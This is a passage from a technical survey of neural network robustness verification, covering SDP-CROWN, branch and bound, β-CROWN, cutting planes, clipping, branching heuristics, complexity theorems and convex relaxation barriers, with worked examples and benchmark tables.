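The last condition requires h to be 0 or z, and the two inequalities require it to be the larger of these. The only difficult constraints are now the quadratic equations, one per neuron.

The next step, called lifting, turns the quadratic equations into linear ones. If the vector v contains the number 1 and all the variables, the entries of the matrix vvᵀ are the products of every pair of entries in v. Lifting treats these products as new variables, with ⟨hz⟩ standing for h times z. The quadratic equation becomes the linear equation ⟨h²⟩ = ⟨hz⟩. The constraint that the matrix have the form vvᵀ is not convex, so the relaxation only requires that the matrix M have a 1 in its corner and be positive semidefinite, meaning that wᵀMw ≥ 0 for every vector w. This implies that ⟨q²⟩ ≥ q² for every linear expression q in the variables.

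This is enough to prove the small network robust. For each neuron,

⟨(2h − z)²⟩ = 4⟨h²⟩ − 4⟨hz⟩ + ⟨z²⟩ = ⟨z²⟩,

so (2h − z)² ≤ ⟨z²⟩, and h ≤ (z + √⟨z²⟩)/2. The inputs lie in [−1, 1], which gives ⟨x₁²⟩ ≤ 1 and ⟨x₂²⟩ ≤ 1. Expanding the squares of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ then gives

⟨z₁²⟩ + ⟨z₂²⟩ = 2⟨x₁²⟩ + 2⟨x₂²⟩ ≤ 4.

Two numbers whose squares sum to at most 4 add up to at most 2√2. So h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + √2 ≤ 1 + √2, or about 2.414, and the margin is at least 0.086. This bound is looser than the exact margin of 0.5, but it is positive.

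The semidefinite relaxation is slow to solve because its matrix has a row and a column for every neuron. Solution time grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) uses the same constraints in a solver that needs less memory. But Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *SDP-CROWN* that semidefinite verifiers remain impractical beyond about 10,000 neurons. In their tests on ℓ₂ perturbations, a full semidefinite verifier proved a small digit classifier robust on 53% of images, and attacks showed that no method could exceed 54%. The verifier took about 18 minutes per image and was too slow to run on any of the other eight networks.

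SDP-CROWN uses semidefinite programming to derive a formula for a linear bound, then uses that formula in ordinary bound propagation, adding one parameter per layer. For example, to bound −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) from below when (x₁, x₂) lies in a disc of radius 1 around the origin, CROWN encloses the disc in a square and obtains −(x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes but replaces the constant 1 with √2/2, about 0.71, because the bound only has to hold on the disc. The bound's minimum over the disc rises from −1.71 to −1.41, which is the function's true minimum there. For n neurons, the constant can shrink by a factor of up to √n.

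On the largest network tested, with about 65,000 neurons, α-CROWN verified 2.5% of small colour photographs and SDP-CROWN verified 63.5%. Attacks showed that at most 72.5% could be verified. However, the networks suited SDP-CROWN because the researchers had retrained all of them to have a small Lipschitz constant, which limits how far the output can move per unit of change in the input. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants alone verified 47.5%.

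SDP-CROWN's bounds are looser on ordinary networks. A weight matrix turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid, which SDP-CROWN encloses in an ellipsoid whose axes follow the coordinates. This enclosure can be far too wide in directions where the tilted ellipsoid is thin. The 2026 affine-image method of Chiu and colleagues keeps the tilted ellipsoid and replaces the computationally demanding matrix constraint with a stricter condition that takes less computation to check. On a photograph classifier without Lipschitz training, at an ℓ₂ radius of 32/255, it verified 39.5% of images, compared with 9% for SDP-CROWN and 0.5% for α-CROWN.

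### Mixed-integer and SMT encodings

Early complete verifiers left the case analysis to general-purpose solvers. The mixed-integer encoding that Tjeng and colleagues used gives each unstable neuron a variable a, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ua, h ≤ z − l(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1.

Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and setting a = 0 forces h = 0. If a can take any value from 0 to 1, the same constraints describe the triangle relaxation. A mixed-integer solver therefore starts from the triangles and recovers the exact ReLUs by fixing the a variables.

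Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers search for values that satisfy a logical combination of constraints, such as linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". Reluplex (2017) extended the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear programs, to handle ReLU constraints. Li and colleagues call it the first scalable SMT-based approach to neural network verification. Marabou builds on Reluplex.

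### Branch and bound

Specialised verifiers do the splitting themselves and use fast bounds in each case. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes this combination, called branch and bound, as the basis of most modern verifiers. A subproblem, in the definition that Akinwande and colleagues give, consists of a subset of the inputs and a set of neurons with fixed signs. The verifier keeps a list of subproblems, which at first contains only the original problem, and repeats four steps:

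1. Take a subproblem off the list and compute a lower bound on its margin.
2. If the bound is positive, discard the subproblem, since it contains no counterexample. This is called pruning.
3. Otherwise, run the real network at the input where the linear bound is lowest. If the network violates the specification there, stop and report the counterexample.
4. Otherwise, choose an unstable neuron. Add one subproblem in which its input satisfies z ≥ 0 and another in which z ≤ 0.

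When the list is empty, the verifier has proved the property. Step 4 provides the benefit because a neuron with a fixed sign is stable and needs no relaxation.

On the small network, the search splits on h₁ and then on h₂:

| Subproblem | Lower bound on the margin | Minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem | 0.5 − x₁ | −0.5 | split on h₁ |
| h₁ off | 2.5 − (z₂/2 + 1) = 1.5 − (x₁ − x₂)/2 | 0.5 | proved |
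| h₁ on | 2.5 − z₁ − (z₂/2 + 1) = 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ | −0.5 | split on h₂ |
| h₁ on, h₂ off | 2.5 − z₁ = 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 | proved |
| h₁ on, h₂ on | 2.5 − z₁ − z₂ = 2.5 − 2x₁ | 0.5 | proved |

The proof ends with three cases, rather than the four checked by hand, because the bound with h₁ off is already positive and the verifier does not need to split that case on h₂.

Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks if the verifier has unlimited time and exactly solves any subproblem in which every neuron has a fixed sign. The network is linear in such a subproblem, so a linear program either finds the true minimum or shows that no input has that combination of signs. There are finitely many combinations, so the search must end.

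Splitting into cases may take very long, because fixing one more neuron along every branch doubles the number of cases. The 121 or so unstable neurons in Tjeng and colleagues' digit classifier allow more than 10³⁶ combinations. Pruning usually removes nearly all of them, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

A tighter bound lets the verifier prune earlier. On the photograph classifier that Chiu and colleagues tested at ℓ₂ radius 32/255, β-CROWN (α-CROWN with splitting) verified 12.5% of images, with up to 150 seconds for each. The affine-image bound verified 39.5% without splitting, in about 25 seconds per image on average, and 49% with branch and bound.

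### Split constraints as multipliers

Fixing h₁ to be off removes its relaxation error and also rules out every input with x₁ + x₂ > 0. A bound computed over the whole box doesn't use this restriction. Suppose the verifier needs a lower bound on 1 − 2x₁ − x₂ when h₁ is off. The minimum over the box is −2, at (1, 1), but z₁ = 2 there, so that point is outside the case.

β-CROWN brings the constraint into the bound with a Lagrange multiplier, a nonnegative number β. Everywhere in the case x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, so adding β(x₁ + x₂) can only lower the expression:

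1 − 2x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1 − (2 − β)x₁ − (1 − β)x₂.

With β = 0 the right-hand side can fall to −2. With β = 1 it is 1 − x₁, which is never below 0. The expression equals 0 at (1, −1), so 0 is the true minimum for the case.

The same idea works at any depth. When the backward pass reaches a neuron with a fixed sign, it adds β to the coefficient of z if the neuron is off and subtracts β if it is on. Every nonnegative β gives a sound bound, so the verifier can optimise the multipliers β together with the slopes α. The implementation of Chiu and colleagues starts each new subproblem from its parent's multipliers, and a few optimisation steps are then enough.

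In principle, β-CROWN could also use the split constraints to tighten the range of every hidden neuron, but *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) notes that existing implementations don't, because hidden neurons greatly outnumber outputs. They compute the hidden ranges once, before the search, and afterwards optimise only the final bound, so a split does not shrink the triangles of the other neurons.

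### Cutting planes

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear inequality that removes part of a relaxation without removing any behaviour that matters to the proof. GCP-CROWN takes cuts from a mixed-integer solver and gives each one its own multiplier. BICCOS derives them from subproblems that the search has already proved. For example, suppose the verifier has proved the case where two neurons are both on. Any remaining counterexample must have at least one of them off, so a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1, where a₁ and a₂ are the neurons' binary variables in the mixed-integer encoding. This inequality helps prune other branches, including those that fix neither neuron.

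Zhou and colleagues ran β-CROWN and BICCOS on the same hardware, with and without their own method, clipping. The table gives the number of properties each combination verified on four sets of image classifiers.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | BICCOS | β-CROWN and clipping | BICCOS and clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 22 | 27 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
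| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 121 | 126 | 131 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet | 135 | 138 | 140 | 144 | 157 |

Cuts alone raised the number of verified properties by two to five per benchmark. They helped most on oval22, the smallest benchmark. On CIFAR-100, even the strongest combination of methods left 37 properties undecided.

### Clipping

Clip-and-Verify updates the hidden ranges that β-CROWN leaves fixed. One of its two versions, complete clipping, recomputes the ranges of selected hidden neurons with the multiplier calculation above. For a single constraint, it finds the best β exactly, because the bound is a piecewise linear function of β that changes slope only where a coefficient crosses zero. In the example above, the slope changes at β = 1 and β = 2, so the method only needs to check β = 0, 1 and 2. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. A round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU,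 compared with 2.47 seconds for a commercial linear programming solver limited to ten iterations.

Relaxed clipping takes less computation. It shrinks the input box to the smallest box that contains every input satisfying the constraint, then recomputes all hidden ranges over that box from linear functions it has already stored. For one network with three hidden layers, this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, while propagating new bounds through the network took 10 seconds. However, some constraints don't shrink the box. For example, if both inputs range from −1 to 1, the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 leaves the box unchanged because each input can still reach both −1 and 1.

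The failed bound on the margin can also serve as a constraint, and with it relaxed clipping proves the small network without any split. The first bound was m ≥ 0.5 − x₁. It is positive wherever x₁ < 0.5, so a counterexample could only have x₁ ≥ 0.5, and the box shrinks to [0.5, 1] × [−1, 1]. There, z₁ and z₂ each lie in [−0.5, 2], and both upper lines become 0.8z + 0.4. The new bound is

m ≥ 2.5 − 0.8(z₁ + z₂) − 0.8 = 1.7 − 1.6x₁,

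which is at least 0.1.

This form of clipping goes well with splits on the inputs, where the verifier divides the range of one input instead of fixing a neuron's sign. Input splits work well for networks with few inputs, such as controllers, but are hopeless for images with thousands. Zhou and colleagues tested three benchmarks of this kind:

| Benchmark | Subproblems without clipping | With complete clipping | Time without clipping | With complete clipping |
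|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc (stability of neural controllers) | 142.3 million | 5.3 million | 115 s | 84 s |
| acasxu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 s | 169 s |
| nn4sys (networks in computer systems) | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 s | 2,846 s |

On lsnc, reducing the number of subproblems by 96% cut the verification time by only 27%, because each subproblem took longer. On nn4sys, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but made verification much slower. Relaxed clipping was the better choice there, and its fastest version took about 1,170 seconds.

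The gain was larger on harder problems. For one controller of a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor, the verifier did not finish within three days without clipping. It finished in 58 hours with relaxed clipping, after 2.6 billion subproblems, and in 22 hours with complete clipping, after 1.1 billion.

### Choosing where to split

The order of splits never affects soundness, but it can greatly change the size of the search. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats the rule for choosing which neuron to split as a separate input to the algorithm, so a verifier can swap one rule for another. A common rule, BaBSR, uses the existing bounds to estimate how much each split would help. Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses BaBSR to shortlist neurons, tries one split on each, and compares the resulting bounds.

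Li and colleagues use the spurious counterexample from step 3 to choose which neuron to split. For each neuron, they multiply the size of its coefficient in the bound by the gap between its upper line and the real ReLU at that point, then choose the neuron with the largest product. They ignore the gap below the ReLU because the optimiser can adjust the slope of the lower line. In the small network, the first candidate counterexample is (1, −1), where z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 2. The upper line is 1 above the ReLU for h₁ and exact for h₂, so the rule selects h₁. In the case where h₁ is on, the next candidate is (1, 1), where the gap for h₂ is 1, and the rule selects h₂.

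The savings were uneven. On a deep photograph classifier, the rule cut the average number of branches from 1,699 with BaBSR to 8, but the average time fell only from 9.8 to 7.1 seconds. On a wide classifier, it needed no more branches than BaBSR on 83% of the problems, but a few very hard ones raised its average from 33,533 to 52,884. The coefficients have to come from the relaxation. When the researchers used gradients of the real network instead, the average on the deep classifier rose from 8 branches to 310,939.

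In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) spend more effort on the first few splits because a poor early choice affects the whole search. For the first five levels, they simulate two successive splits for each shortlisted neuron before choosing which neuron to split. In Marabou, they score a split by the number of other neurons it stabilises. If it stabilises *a* neurons in one branch and *b* in the other, the score is *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1). This favours balanced splits, so one that stabilises 5 neurons in each branch scores about 2.3, while one that stabilises 9 in one branch and 1 in the other scores about 0.8.

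Lookahead makes easy problems slower to solve. One took 2.48 seconds instead of 0.22, while a hard one took 66 seconds instead of 538. The largest gain in solved problems was on one Marabou benchmark, from 30 to 47 out of 235. On four networks that classify digits, adding lookahead to each of two existing rules led to anywhere from three fewer solved problems to eleven more. In α,β-CROWN, the verifier that combines α-CROWN and β-CROWN, lookahead took 15% to 24% less time on average than FSB on properties that required a search. It solved two more problems across six image benchmarks.

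Other perturbation sets need other kinds of split. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) covers attacks that change up to five pixels by any amount. A 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, too many to check one at a time. Each subproblem consists of a set of pixels and a limit on how many changed pixels may lie outside it. A split either divides the set into smaller, overlapping ones or fixes one more pixel as changed. If the linear bounds still fail once all five pixels are fixed, a mixed-integer solver decides the case, so the method is complete whenever that solver is. The method verified 87.2% of the test problems on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, compared with 42.5% and 61.4% for the strongest earlier verifier.

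## What theorems show about the limits

Every complete verifier described so far can take exponential time, and every practical relaxation fails to verify some robust networks. Theorems help show which of these failures better engineering could remove. They concern three questions: whether any algorithm can verify a given network quickly, how tight a given kind of relaxation can be on that network, and whether another network that computes the same function would be easier to verify.

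### How fast any verifier can be

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that can be checked quickly. Here the certificate is the counterexample itself, which can be checked by running the network once. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time algorithm for one would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP. No such algorithm is known. The theorem covers any ReLU network and any property made of linear inequalities on its inputs and outputs.

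The proof turns a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables with "or". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. The network has one input per variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true, so "not x₃" becomes 1 − x₃. For the clause "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", one neuron computes

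ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃)) = ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂),

which is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false.

Real inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, and setting every variable to 1/2 makes all the clause neurons 0. The network therefore needs a penalty for each variable:

1/2 − ReLU(x − 1/2) − ReLU(1/2 − x).

This is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. (Katz and colleagues use a different pair of ReLUs, which as printed also accepts x = 1/2. The penalty here closes that gap.)

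The margin is the sum of all clause neurons and all penalties. It is never negative, and it is zero only at an assignment that satisfies the formula. The inputs range over the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/2 around the point where every input is 1/2. The margin is positive throughout this ball exactly when the formula has no solution. A fast verifier for local robustness could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, even if it handled only networks with one hidden layer.

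Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so deciding whether a property holds is coNP-complete. Unless NP equals coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt, no proof method, existing or future, can give every true property a proof short enough to check in polynomial time.

Without ReLUs, the network is affine and verification is a linear program. But *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that if each weight can vary within a tiny interval, verifying an affine network is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

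Verification also remains hard when the network's shape is restricted. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) studies ReLU networks only four neurons wide that run repeatedly on their own output. Proving a property of them is coNP-complete. If the number of repetitions has no limit, no algorithm can always estimate the lowest output to within an error below 1/4.

Having few inputs helps more. With d inputs, one hidden layer of n neurons divides the input space into at most about nᵈ regions, so for a fixed d a verifier can check them all in polynomial time. However, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that the exponent has to grow with d. Under a standard assumption, no algorithm can decide whether such a network's output is ever positive in time f(d) times a fixed power of the network's size, for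 any function f.

### Approximate answers

Froese and colleagues also prove that approximating a network's maximum output within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, because such an approximation would distinguish a maximum of zero from a positive one, which is already NP-hard. A verifier needs only a good enough lower bound, but settling for this kind of approximation doesn't make the problem easier in the worst case.

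*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves a similar result for the certified radius. Let r₀ be the distance from an example to its nearest adversarial example in the ℓ₁ norm, which sums the absolute changes to all coordinates. A verifier certifies some radius r no larger than r₀. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee that r₀/r stays below about ln n for every network with n neurons.

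The proof starts from the set cover problem, which asks for the smallest number of sets from a collection that together contain every element. Earlier work had shown that, for n elements, approximating this number within a factor below about ln n is NP-hard. The network has one input per set, and the example to verify has every input at 0. Raising an input to 1 selects its set and adds 1 to the ℓ₁ distance. The output becomes positive only if every element belongs to a selected set. With d sets, an input counts as selected only above 1 − 1/d, so stopping short of 1 saves an attacker almost no distance. If the smallest cover has k sets, the nearest adversarial example is at a distance between k(1 − 1/d) and k.

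This argument fails for the ℓ∞ norm, because an attacker can raise every input to 1 with a perturbation of size 1. The theorem is also asymptotic, so it does not imply a ninefold error for any particular network of 10,000 neurons, even though ln 10,000 is about 9.

### Worst cases and trained networks

The networks in these proofs are built to encode puzzles, so the proofs do not show that a network trained to recognise digits is hard to verify at a useful radius. Katz and colleagues verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. This could in principle have required checking 2³⁰⁰ cases, but the depth of nested splits always stayed well below 300. Around one input, the proof took 14,560 seconds at radius 0.1 and 6 seconds at radius 0.01.

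*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that exact verification stays hard when random noise perturbs the parameters, and so that hard networks are not rare exceptions that a slight change to the weights would remove. However, the noise is added to networks built to encode a puzzle, not to trained ones. None of these theorems describes the networks that gradient descent produces, so only experiments can show how hard those are to verify.

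### The single-neuron barrier

A method can also fail because its relaxation is too loose, however long it runs. Salman and colleagues proved such a limit for methods that enclose each activation separately in a convex region, given bounds l and u on its input. For a ReLU, the tightest such region is a triangle, so none of these methods can give a better bound than the triangle linear program built from the same l and u.

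The theorem of Salman and colleagues also covers dual methods. Some of these start from the original problem, with exact ReLUs, and replace each layer's equations with linear penalties. Their best bound is the same as the triangle relaxation's, even though they never use a triangle.

This is because the penalties split the minimisation into separate problems, mostly one per neuron. Each problem minimises a linear function of the neuron's input z and output h over the ReLU's graph. The triangle is the convex hull of that graph, so minimising over the triangle gives the same minimum. A duality theorem then shows that the best penalties attain the linear program's minimum.

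The result requires a convex perturbation set and layers in which no two outputs share an input. It covers ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling over non-overlapping windows. It applies to intervals, CROWN, α-CROWN, DeepPoly, and Wong and Kolter's dual method. α-CROWN can beat a linear program built from looser neuron bounds, but not one whose neuron bounds also come from solving linear programs.

No method in this family can prove the small network robust, because its neuron ranges are already exact and the linear program still gives −0.5.

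The barrier applies only to regions that relate a ReLU to its own input z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) gets past it by relating the neuron's output to all the values that feed into z, while still treating one neuron at a time. In the small network, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) never exceeds 1 + x₂, because x₁ is at most 1 and x₂ is at least −1. Similarly, h₂ never exceeds 1 − x₂. Adding the two inequalities gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, which gives the exact margin of 0.5.

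The theorem does not determine how far the linear program's bound lies below the true minimum. The gap is zero if no neuron is unstable, but Salman and colleagues measured large gaps on many trained networks. They also point out that the barrier does not necessarily prevent training a network on which the relaxation is accurate.

### The barrier for groups of neurons

Relaxing several neurons together avoids the single-neuron barrier, but Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that a similar limit remains. Even the tightest possible layer-by-layer relaxation, which takes the convex hull of each whole layer's behaviour, can have arbitrarily large error.

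One input is enough for an example. Let t range over [−1, 1], and let the first hidden layer compute u₁ = ReLU(t + 1) and u₂ = ReLU(t). As t increases, the point (u₁, u₂) moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then in another from (1, 0) to (2, 1). Let the rest of the network compute the margin

m = 2|u₁ − 1| + 2|u₂ − 1/2| − 1/2,

using two ReLUs for each absolute value. Everywhere on the path, m is at least 1/2, so the property holds. But any convex set that contains the path also contains (1, 1/2), the midpoint between its two ends, where m is −1/2. The relaxation of the later layers has to allow every point that the earlier layers pass on, so it can't remove this one. The lower bound is therefore at most −1/2, and multiplying the output by a constant makes the error as large as one likes.

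Constraints that span several layers would solve this example. Mao and colleagues also consider relaxations that take the exact hull of any run of consecutive layers, up to a fixed fraction of the network's depth. For every fraction below 1, they make the relaxation inexact by separating the two halves of the example with enough layers that do nothing, so only the hull of the entire network is always exact. They checked all their proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language.

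The added layers are artificial, and a verifier could delete them before it starts. The theorem shows that no fixed method is exact on every network, but a method could still succeed on a particular one.

An exact relaxation can still be impractical. For a network with one hidden layer, minimizing over the convex hull of that layer always gives the exact minimum. The 3-SAT network above has one hidden layer, so this minimization is NP-hard.

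Splitting into cases makes the layer-by-layer hull complete. Mao and colleagues show that, in the worst case, branch and bound needs no more subproblems with the hull than with a single-neuron relaxation, and sometimes exponentially fewer. Their comparison requires exact bounds in every subproblem, but a real verifier moves on as soon as a bound is positive. The comparison also excludes the time needed to compute each hull.

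### Whether another network would be easier

Networks that compute the same function can differ in how easy they are to bound. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always zero, but when x ranges over [−1, 1], interval arithmetic gives the bounds [−1, 1]. A network whose weights are all zero computes the same function, and its interval bounds are exact.

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that, for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded domain and any tolerance δ, some ReLU network approximates f and has interval bounds within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on every box in the domain. Interval bounds are therefore precise enough in principle for almost any purpose, provided the network is suitably chosen.

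One way to build such a network is to divide the range of f into thin horizontal slices:

1. Lay a fine grid over the domain. For each slice, list every box made of grid cells on which f stays above the slice.
2. Give each listed box a bump, a small network whose output is 1 on the box and falls to 0 just outside it. Intervals bound a bump exactly both inside its box and well away from it.
3. Add the bumps for each slice and cap the sum at 1. The result indicates whether f is above that slice.
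4. Multiply each result by the thickness of its slice and add them all up.

The number of bumps grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so a network built this way for images would be impossibly large. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem to other activations that can form a step-like curve, such as the sigmoid.

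The tolerance δ is necessary. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that no ReLU network that computes |x| has exact interval bounds on every box. The proof uses induction over the network's operations to show that if two inputs have the same output v, then the computed range of some smaller box strictly between them also contains v. For |x|, the inputs −1 and 1 both give 1, so the computed range of some box strictly between them contains 1, although |x| is less than 1 everywhere in that box. For example, on [−1/2, 1/2], the usual network, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has an interval upper bound of 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, but |x| is at most 1/2.

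In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) asked the same question about tighter relaxations. For each kind of continuous piecewise linear function, the table shows whether every function of that kind can be computed by some network with exact bounds on every box.

| Relaxation | Monotone, one input | Convex, one input | Any, one input | max(x, y) |
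|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | yes | no | no | no |
| Linear bounds, lower slope fixed at 0 or at 1 | yes | yes | open in 2023 | no |
| Triangles | yes | yes | open in 2023 | no |
| Hull of a whole layer | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Tighter relaxations also give exact bounds for more of the networks that compute a given function. For a convex function with n linear pieces, the relaxation whose lower bound has slope 0 gives exact bounds for only one network of a standard one-layer form, while the triangle relaxation does so for 2ⁿ⁻¹ networks of a similar form.

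The last column is surprising because max(x, y) is a simple function. It increases with both inputs, so its exact range over a box follows from two corners. The obvious network for it computes y + ReLU(x − y). On [0, 1]², the upper line of the triangle relaxation bounds this output by y + (x − y + 1)/2, which reaches 3/2 at (1, 1), while the true maximum is 1.

The proof that no other network does better uses a small neighborhood of a point where x = y. Because a finite network has finitely many linear regions, the point can be chosen so that each neuron in this neighborhood either never switches or switches exactly on the line x = y. There the network simplifies to a linear function plus a multiple of ReLU(x − y), without loosening its triangle bounds. The only network of this form that equals max(x, y) is the obvious one, y + ReLU(x − y), whose bound is too loose.

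This argument depends on requiring exact bounds on every box, including very small ones. For a single fixed box the problem disappears. On [0, 1]², the network

1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(y + ReLU(x − y)))

also computes max(x, y), and plain intervals bound it by exactly [0, 1]. The two outer ReLUs clip the output to its known range. On the smaller box [0, 1/2]², the interval bound is still [0, 1], although the true maximum is 1/2.

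Mao and colleagues use this kind of clipping to prove that, for any one perturbation set, every ReLU network has an equivalent that the layer-by-layer hull bounds exactly. The theorem does not establish the advantage over single-neuron relaxations that they present it as showing, because clipping makes even intervals exact on one box, and the impossibility result they cite for max(x, y) concerns every box. The theorem also doesn't help a verifier, because the clip requires the exact bounds in advance. Their analysis of y + ReLU(x − y) is better evidence of an advantage, since a multi-neuron relaxation bounds this network exactly on [0, 1]² without a clip.

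A verifier can prove local robustness with inexact bounds if their error is smaller than the margin. The impossibility results for |x| and max(x, y) concern exact bounds, so they cannot by themselves explain why a verifier fails on a trained classifier. The 2019 approximation theorem shows that networks with small enough errors exist even when the bounds are computed with intervals, but it does not show that training can find one of a practical size. According to Baader, Müller and colleagues, the best methods for training verifiable networks in 2023 used intervals because tighter relaxations had led to harder optimisation problems.

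## Controlled experiments on what relaxations lose

The triangle linear program gives the best single-neuron bound, but the barrier theorem does not establish how loose that bound is on trained networks. Salman and colleagues measured this by solving the program in its most computationally demanding form and comparing the results with those from attacks and an exact solver. The bounds were very loose on networks trained in the usual way and much tighter on networks trained with verification in mind. Later work has mostly built on that difference by training networks to minimise the bound itself.

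### The barrier experiment

The experiment compared three single-neuron bounds. Wong and Kolter's backward pass with fixed slopes required the least computation. An intermediate version kept the first method's ranges for hidden neurons but solved the last linear program exactly. The full version solved two linear programs for every hidden neuron and then one for every rival class. The computations took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes.

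The networks classified digits or small colour photographs. Some were fully connected, with one hidden layer of 500 neurons or two of 100, and others were convolutional. Each had ordinary training, adversarial training (on examples that PGD finds during training), or training on Wong and Kolter's bound. For some of the digit networks, the researchers also ran Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer solver with a one-hour limit.

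The table gives shares of the digit test images, converted from the published error rates. All rows are for networks with two hidden layers, except the one marked otherwise.

| Training, ℓ∞ radius | Cheapest bound | Full linear program | Proved by exact solver | Not refuted by exact solver | Surviving PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.02 | 64.89% | 73.59% | 86.52% | 89.84% | 89.94% |
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 24.15% | 34.30% | 51.33% | 79.57% | 79.63% |
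| Adversarial, 0.1 | 28.66% | 38.41% | 65.63% | 83.75% | 84.14% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 (one hidden layer) | 32.50% | 39.86% | 69.19% | 85.64% | 88.49% |
| On the bound, 0.1 | 81.68% | 82.76% | 85.55% | 85.55% | 86.61% |

In the three middle rows, the full linear program narrowed the gap between the bound that takes the least compute and the attack's result by less than a fifth. For the network trained on the bound, even the method that takes the least compute came within four points of the exact answer.

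A second test used binary search to find the largest radius that each method could certify, for ten images from each dataset. For digits, the smallest radius at which a PGD attack succeeded was typically 1.5 to 5 times the largest certified radius for ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and less than 1.5 times for networks trained on the bound. For photographs, the ratio was 1.5 to 2 for all three kinds of training. Networks with random, untrained weights gave similar results.

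A gap between proof and attack can come from a weak proof, a weak attack or both. The exact solver partly separates the two. For the network with one hidden layer, the gap between the full linear program and PGD is 48.63 points:

- At least 29.33 points are the relaxation's fault, because the exact solver proved that many more images robust.
- At least 2.85 points are the attack's fault, because the solver found counterexamples that PGD had missed.
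- The other 16.45 points are images on which the solver ran out of time, and either cause is possible.

The radius test had no exact solver to compare with, so the factor of 5 is an upper limit on the relaxation's error. The gaps in most later experiments are also upper limits, because those experiments report only a proof and an attack.

### What later methods recovered

Salman and colleagues listed three sources of looseness: separate ranges that ignore links between neurons, errors that build up from layer to layer, and the relaxation of each unstable neuron. Multi-neuron methods address the first source, and branch and bound addresses the third. In 2026 Chiu and colleagues tested both approaches on small convolutional networks from the barrier experiment, though with ℓ₂ perturbations. Verifiers that split the problem into cases could run for up to 150 seconds per image.

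| Method | Digits, ordinary training, radius 0.15 | Digits, adversarial training, radius 0.25 | Photographs, ordinary training, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 3% | 0% | 5% |
| β-CROWN (splitting) | 29.5% | 2.5% | 24% |
| BICCOS (splitting and cuts) | 30.5% | 3.5% | 25% |
| SDP-CROWN (joint bounds) | 42% | 33% | 34.5% |
| Affine-image bounds | 69% | 90.5% | 51.5% |
| Affine-image bounds and splitting | 86.5% | 96.5% | 61.5% |
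| Surviving PGD | 98% | 98.5% | 75.5% |

On the adversarially trained digit network, nearly all of the gap came from weak proofs. Splitting alone recovered very little of it, while treating the neurons jointly recovered almost all of it. But the ℓ₂ setting favours joint methods because separate ranges fit a round ball badly, so these results probably overstate how much they would recover in the ℓ∞ setting.

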